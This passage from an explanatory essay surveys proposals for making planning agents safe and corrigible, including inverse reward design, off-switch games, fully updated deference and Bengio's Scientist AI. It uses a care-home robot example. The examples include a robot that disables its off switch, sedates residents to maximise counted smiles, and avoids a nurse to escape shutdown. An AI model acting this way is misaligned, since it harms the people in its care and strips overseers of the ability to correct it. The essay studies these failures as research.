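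The loss in performance can be small. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents directly on the true reward to see how much improvement was possible. Their χ² penalty achieved about 85% of that improvement in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The base policy in the pandemic task was much worse than the best possible one, and an agent that must stay close to mediocre behavior can't improve on it very much.

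A quantilizer has the same difficulty with good ideas. Suppose the robot thinks of a wonderful new activity that a carer would choose once in a million hours. At q = 0.01, the robot chooses it at most once in 10,000 hours. The new activity is even rarer than the sedative because the rule limits plans by how unusual they are, regardless of how good they are. A pessimistic agent would wait for its mentor to think of the activity first.

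Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a drawback of MONA with a famous move AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer wouldn't have approved it, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. MONA's agents could still be better than people at many things, since recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one. But because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They suggest monitoring for cheating first, and developing MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

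Guardrails need to be precise to avoid blocking harmless plans. A detector that flags every sleepy resident would catch more plans to sedate residents, but it would also stop the robot from letting anyone nap after lunch. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* predicts that such checks will cost more as agents become more capable. It cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much. Developers would be tempted to save money by checking less or letting their agents plan further ahead, so the essay concludes that safety would depend on getting every developer to pay for the checks.

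## Can the agent be given a better objective?

Guardrails leave the objective of a robot that counts smiles unchanged, so some researchers would rather change the planner's objective itself. Several of them would start by making the planner uncertain about its goal.

### Treating the cost function as a clue

Designers write a cost function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what its designers want, given the situations they wrote it for.

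In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. A robot that knows which maps she used can reason differently. It gives a set of weights w for the true reward a probability proportional to

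P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the weights seemed beforehand, and φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows Alice's function on her own maps. β measures how good a designer she is, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every possible design look good. Her maps contain no lava, so φ is zero for lava and the lava weight has no effect on the calculation. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her function, and a huge penalty for it remains as plausible as before.

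The care home's designers tested their cost function in a lounge with no medicine cabinet. Suppose the robot therefore thinks that the true cost of sedating people might include an extra 0, 20 or 60 points an hour, with equal probability. The sedative then costs −36, −16 or 24. The average is −9.3, slightly lower than the −9 for telling jokes, so a robot that averages still chooses the sedative. Its uncertainty doesn't help, because it acts exactly like a robot with one fixed cost function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the highest plausible cost, which is 24 for the sedative, so it tells jokes.

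On maps with 5% lava, their robot avoided it substantially better than one that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading stood for lava. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because some lava squares then looked like targets. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps but not on later ones, and the robot headed for a target that both detected. A care-home robot could likewise favor actions that produced both smiles and conversation if the two had always occurred together.

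This method narrows the gap between what designers intend and what they write down. But it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. For example, if none of them includes the residents' dignity, the robot can't be cautious about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

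### A planner that asks

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does, including when she corrects the robot, so it has a reason to ask her what she wants.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest game of this kind. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. When the care-home robot disabled its switch to tell more jokes, it treated the nurse like a power cut, as an interruption unrelated to whether the jokes were any good. In the off-switch game, the robot treats the person reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad for her. If she always judges correctly, the robot can't gain by stopping her.

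*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example about booking a hotel, and the same numbers can be used for a dance in the lounge. Suppose the robot thinks the dance's value to the residents is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60 points. Going ahead without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks a nurse who knows the true value, she has a 60% chance of approving, and the dances she would approve are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

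Now suppose the robot is more confident and estimates that the value lies between −10 and 90. Going ahead is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage of asking shrinks from 8 points to half a point. A few mistaken answers are enough to eliminate that advantage.

| Possible value of the dance | Go ahead | Ask a perfect nurse | Ask a nurse who is wrong 5% of the time | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
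|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 | 1.2% |

If the nurse is wrong one time in 20, the more confident robot holds the dance without asking. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking. The outcome then depends on the robot's initial beliefs about what people want, which may be as hard for designers to get right as a cost function.

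Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is

σ² × r − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules it),

where r is how quickly her chance of approving rises with the plan's true value. The incentive falls if the robot becomes more certain, or if her decisions have less to do with what is good for her. Sometimes it should fall. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't obey a toddler who presses a big red button. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people judge imperfectly, a robot must be uncertain for it to leave its switch alone. But designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, since it would no longer know what to propose.

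Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth asking if the robot knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

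| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving whenever she has the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the best assistant ask less. If the assistant can first tell her everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always asking. If instead she can tell it everything she has observed, it never needs to ask.

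### When the robot misreads people

A robot can also go wrong by misunderstanding why people act as they do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At the crucial point, shape A needs only a block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes the person acts as if she were building alone.

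Suppose she wants shape A, but the robot starts out 70% sure that she wants B. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the odds on A double and the robot's belief in A rises from 30% to 46%. That is still less than half, so the robot finishes B. If she puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also finishes B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will finish B whatever she does.

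Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses her moves partly to tell it what she wants. If she wanted B, she could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. They prove that in one class of games this assumption lets the person achieve any goal she wants, whatever the robot believed at first. People don't always act to send a message, but Lazarski and Fisac argue that the assumption at least makes a robot more responsive to them.

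### The problem of fully updated deference

The robot's incentive to accept correction also shrinks as it learns, and a robot that foresees this may resist correction before it has learned anything. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument.

Suppose the robot knows that the residents want either lively or quiet afternoons, and thinks each is equally likely. A nurse who knows the answer is coming to switch it off. If the robot guesses, the afternoon will be worth 10 points for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, or 5 on average. If it lets her switch it off, she will run the afternoon herself, less efficiently, for 7 points. With only these two options, the robot should welcome being switched off. But it could also avoid her, watch the residents for an hour until it knows what they want, and then organize an afternoon worth 9. The nurse's knowledge gives the robot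 a reason to learn from her, but not necessarily a reason to obey her.

If the robot learns what people want, dodging the nurse may do little harm. But it could learn the wrong thing and become sure of it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about their favorite color. Asking it to stop wouldn't help, because it has no doubt that people want the paperclips.

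The dispute is between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads the center. Even if the objection is right, uncertainty can help, because a robot that asks while it is still learning gives its designers time to notice their mistakes. Uncertainty was supposed to protect them if they got the goal wrong, but they still have to specify correctly how the robot should learn from people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to do what is best for a person, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

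### How well do such planners work?

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a planner for a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and the assistant can't see the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, with a network that predicts the person's next action and which block belongs in each position. The search uses these predictions to score each action the assistant could take.

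A simulated person needed 158 actions to build a house with the planning assistant, compared with 200 alone, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. An assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning barely helped, apparently because it had to learn both what the goal was and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. Human players rated the planning assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. The planning assistant also accepted corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

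These tests are encouraging, but they leave out the hardest part of the gap between intention and cost function. Each player had a definite blueprint, and the true reward was how closely the building matched it. The residents of a care home have no such blueprint for what they want. The assistant's guess about the goal also came from a trained network, and that network could still learn the wrong cue, as the critic that valued tea cups did.

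Language models offer a way to handle goals that people can describe only in words. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have a model list what a user might mean and simulate the answers to a possible question. The model asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household planning tasks with simulated users, this method satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned longer. The method's performance with real users depends on how closely they resemble the users it simulates.

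### Finding a person inside the world model

A good enough world model of the care home already represents the residents and, in some form, what they want. Designers may be able to find that part of the model and use it as the planner's objective, instead of writing their own definition of what the residents want.

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, describes how this might work for a planner like EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that learns from less data. Engineers would first train the world model only to predict. One program would then look for the part of the model that represents a particular person and work out how she would behave in many situations. A second program would infer her goals from that behavior and pass them to the planner's search.

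The method for inferring a person's goals from her behavior favors goals that are simple and that she pursues well. It divides each goal's prior probability, which is higher for simpler goals, by the probability that random behavior would achieve the goal better than she does. Suppose random behavior would do better than a nurse at keeping residents company one time in 1,000, and at keeping the tables clear one time in ten. If both goals are equally simple, company comes out 100 times as probable. Because the method doesn't assume that she pursues her goals perfectly, it doesn't have to count her mistakes as part of them.

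Finding her is much harder. According to the proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs that a neural network's world model is running. The search might also settle on something like a chess program, which has a simpler goal and pursues it better than people pursue theirs. A commenter suggested looking for what becomes active when the agent is thinking about the person. But the agent's representations of what she wants, what she would say she wants, and what the nurses believe she wants might all become active together, and in the recordings these may nearly always agree. A planner that optimizes for what she would say she wants could persuade her to say she wants something else.

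Hibbard met this difficulty when he asked how an agent could find John Smith's health in its model. The proposal's only experiment was very small and used short lists of goals and behaviors written out in advance. Even if the method worked, it would close only the gap between what the designers intended and the cost function. One co-author came to think that the main problem was inner misalignment, since the search would still use learned shortcuts that might optimize for something else.

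### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Byrnes doubts that a powerful agent can be made trustworthy by a reward that depends only on its outward actions and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he calls such rewards "behaviorist" and includes nearly all rewards used in AI research among them. Under a behaviorist reward, an agent is penalized for stealing only when it gets caught.

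Byrnes argues that people have rewards of another kind. You can feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is on another continent and will never know what you thought. Curiosity is a simpler example, and some AI systems already have a version of it. He takes human compassion and pride as evidence that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless, and he wants to find out how they work.

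His hypothesis begins with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and human touch. Their signals train a predictor, but only when a person is actually there. When nobody is, the predictor stops learning but keeps running, and it responds to thoughts about people. Its output feeds into the reward. Because the reward depends on a predictor and not only on what someone sees, believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. Otherwise, someone could feel better by closing their eyes.

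Suppose the care-home robot had a predictor like this, trained on the robot's internal activity while residents in front of it were in distress. Planning to frighten someone would then itself carry a penalty, whether or not a nurse could ever find out. Byrnes also describes pride as a reward for imagining that people you admire approve of what you are doing. This reward applies to the present action as well as the eventual result. An agent with such motives could prefer plans in which people remain in control throughout over plans that take control away and return it later.

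Here the reward would use the tools for reading a network's representations that Byrnes recommended in 2026, and he notes that this makes the distinction between inner and outer alignment less useful. Rewarding an agent for thoughts that look kind may also change how it represents unkind ones, until the predictor no longer recognizes them. People do something similar when they avoid thinking about those they have hurt.

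Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He has no code for such a reward, nobody has yet shown that one would make an artificial agent kind, and his account of the brain is a hypothesis. He also hasn't settled when the critic should stop learning from the reward. If the critic learns too much, the agent exploits every flaw in the reward, and if it learns too little, the agent's goals depend on accidents of its early experience. He rejected Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward because he thought every setting was dangerous, and he thinks researchers first need a family of reward functions with at least some safe settings. Choosing a setting would still take experiments, and an agent that was kind in testing might turn out to care about other AIs and not about people.

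### A predictor with no goal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build a system with no goals of its own. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more plausible theories. The system would treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as something to imitate.

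Suppose someone asks whether a new drug in the tea would harm a resident. A theory with 80% of the weight predicts a 1% chance of harm, and a rival with 20% predicts a 60% chance. The combined chance of harm is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 13%. Bengio proposes using such estimates as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose chance of harm is above a set limit. With a limit of 1%, the robot couldn't serve the tea, even though the leading theory predicts only a 1% chance of harm.

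Bengio's 2025 proposal mainly addresses the gap between simulated and real outcomes, because the system considers several theories instead of relying on one. The system has no cost function that could be wrong and no critic that could learn one badly, so it avoids the other two gaps. But the proposal was a research plan and included no test of a complete system.

The usual objection is that the goal returns as soon as somebody acts on the predictor's answers. LeCun's planner already contains a predictor with no goals, its world model. The search and the cost function turn it into an agent. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could write a short program that uses it to predict how many smiles each of 1,000 plans would bring, then carries out the best one. The Scientist AI would correctly predict 40 for the sedative, and the resulting system would behave like the care home's old robot, but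 with better forecasts.

Using the predictor only as a guardrail avoids building that program, but someone still has to define harm. A definition that covers only injuries would allow the sedative, and a powerful search could still find plans whose harm the predictor underestimates. Training could also introduce an aim in a subtler way. People act on forecasts, so a system trained to be right could be rewarded for forecasts that make themselves true. For example, if it predicts that a resident will be lonely and the nurses then stop inviting her to tea, the forecast will come true. Designers can instead ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, but they could then never check the forecasts that people had used.
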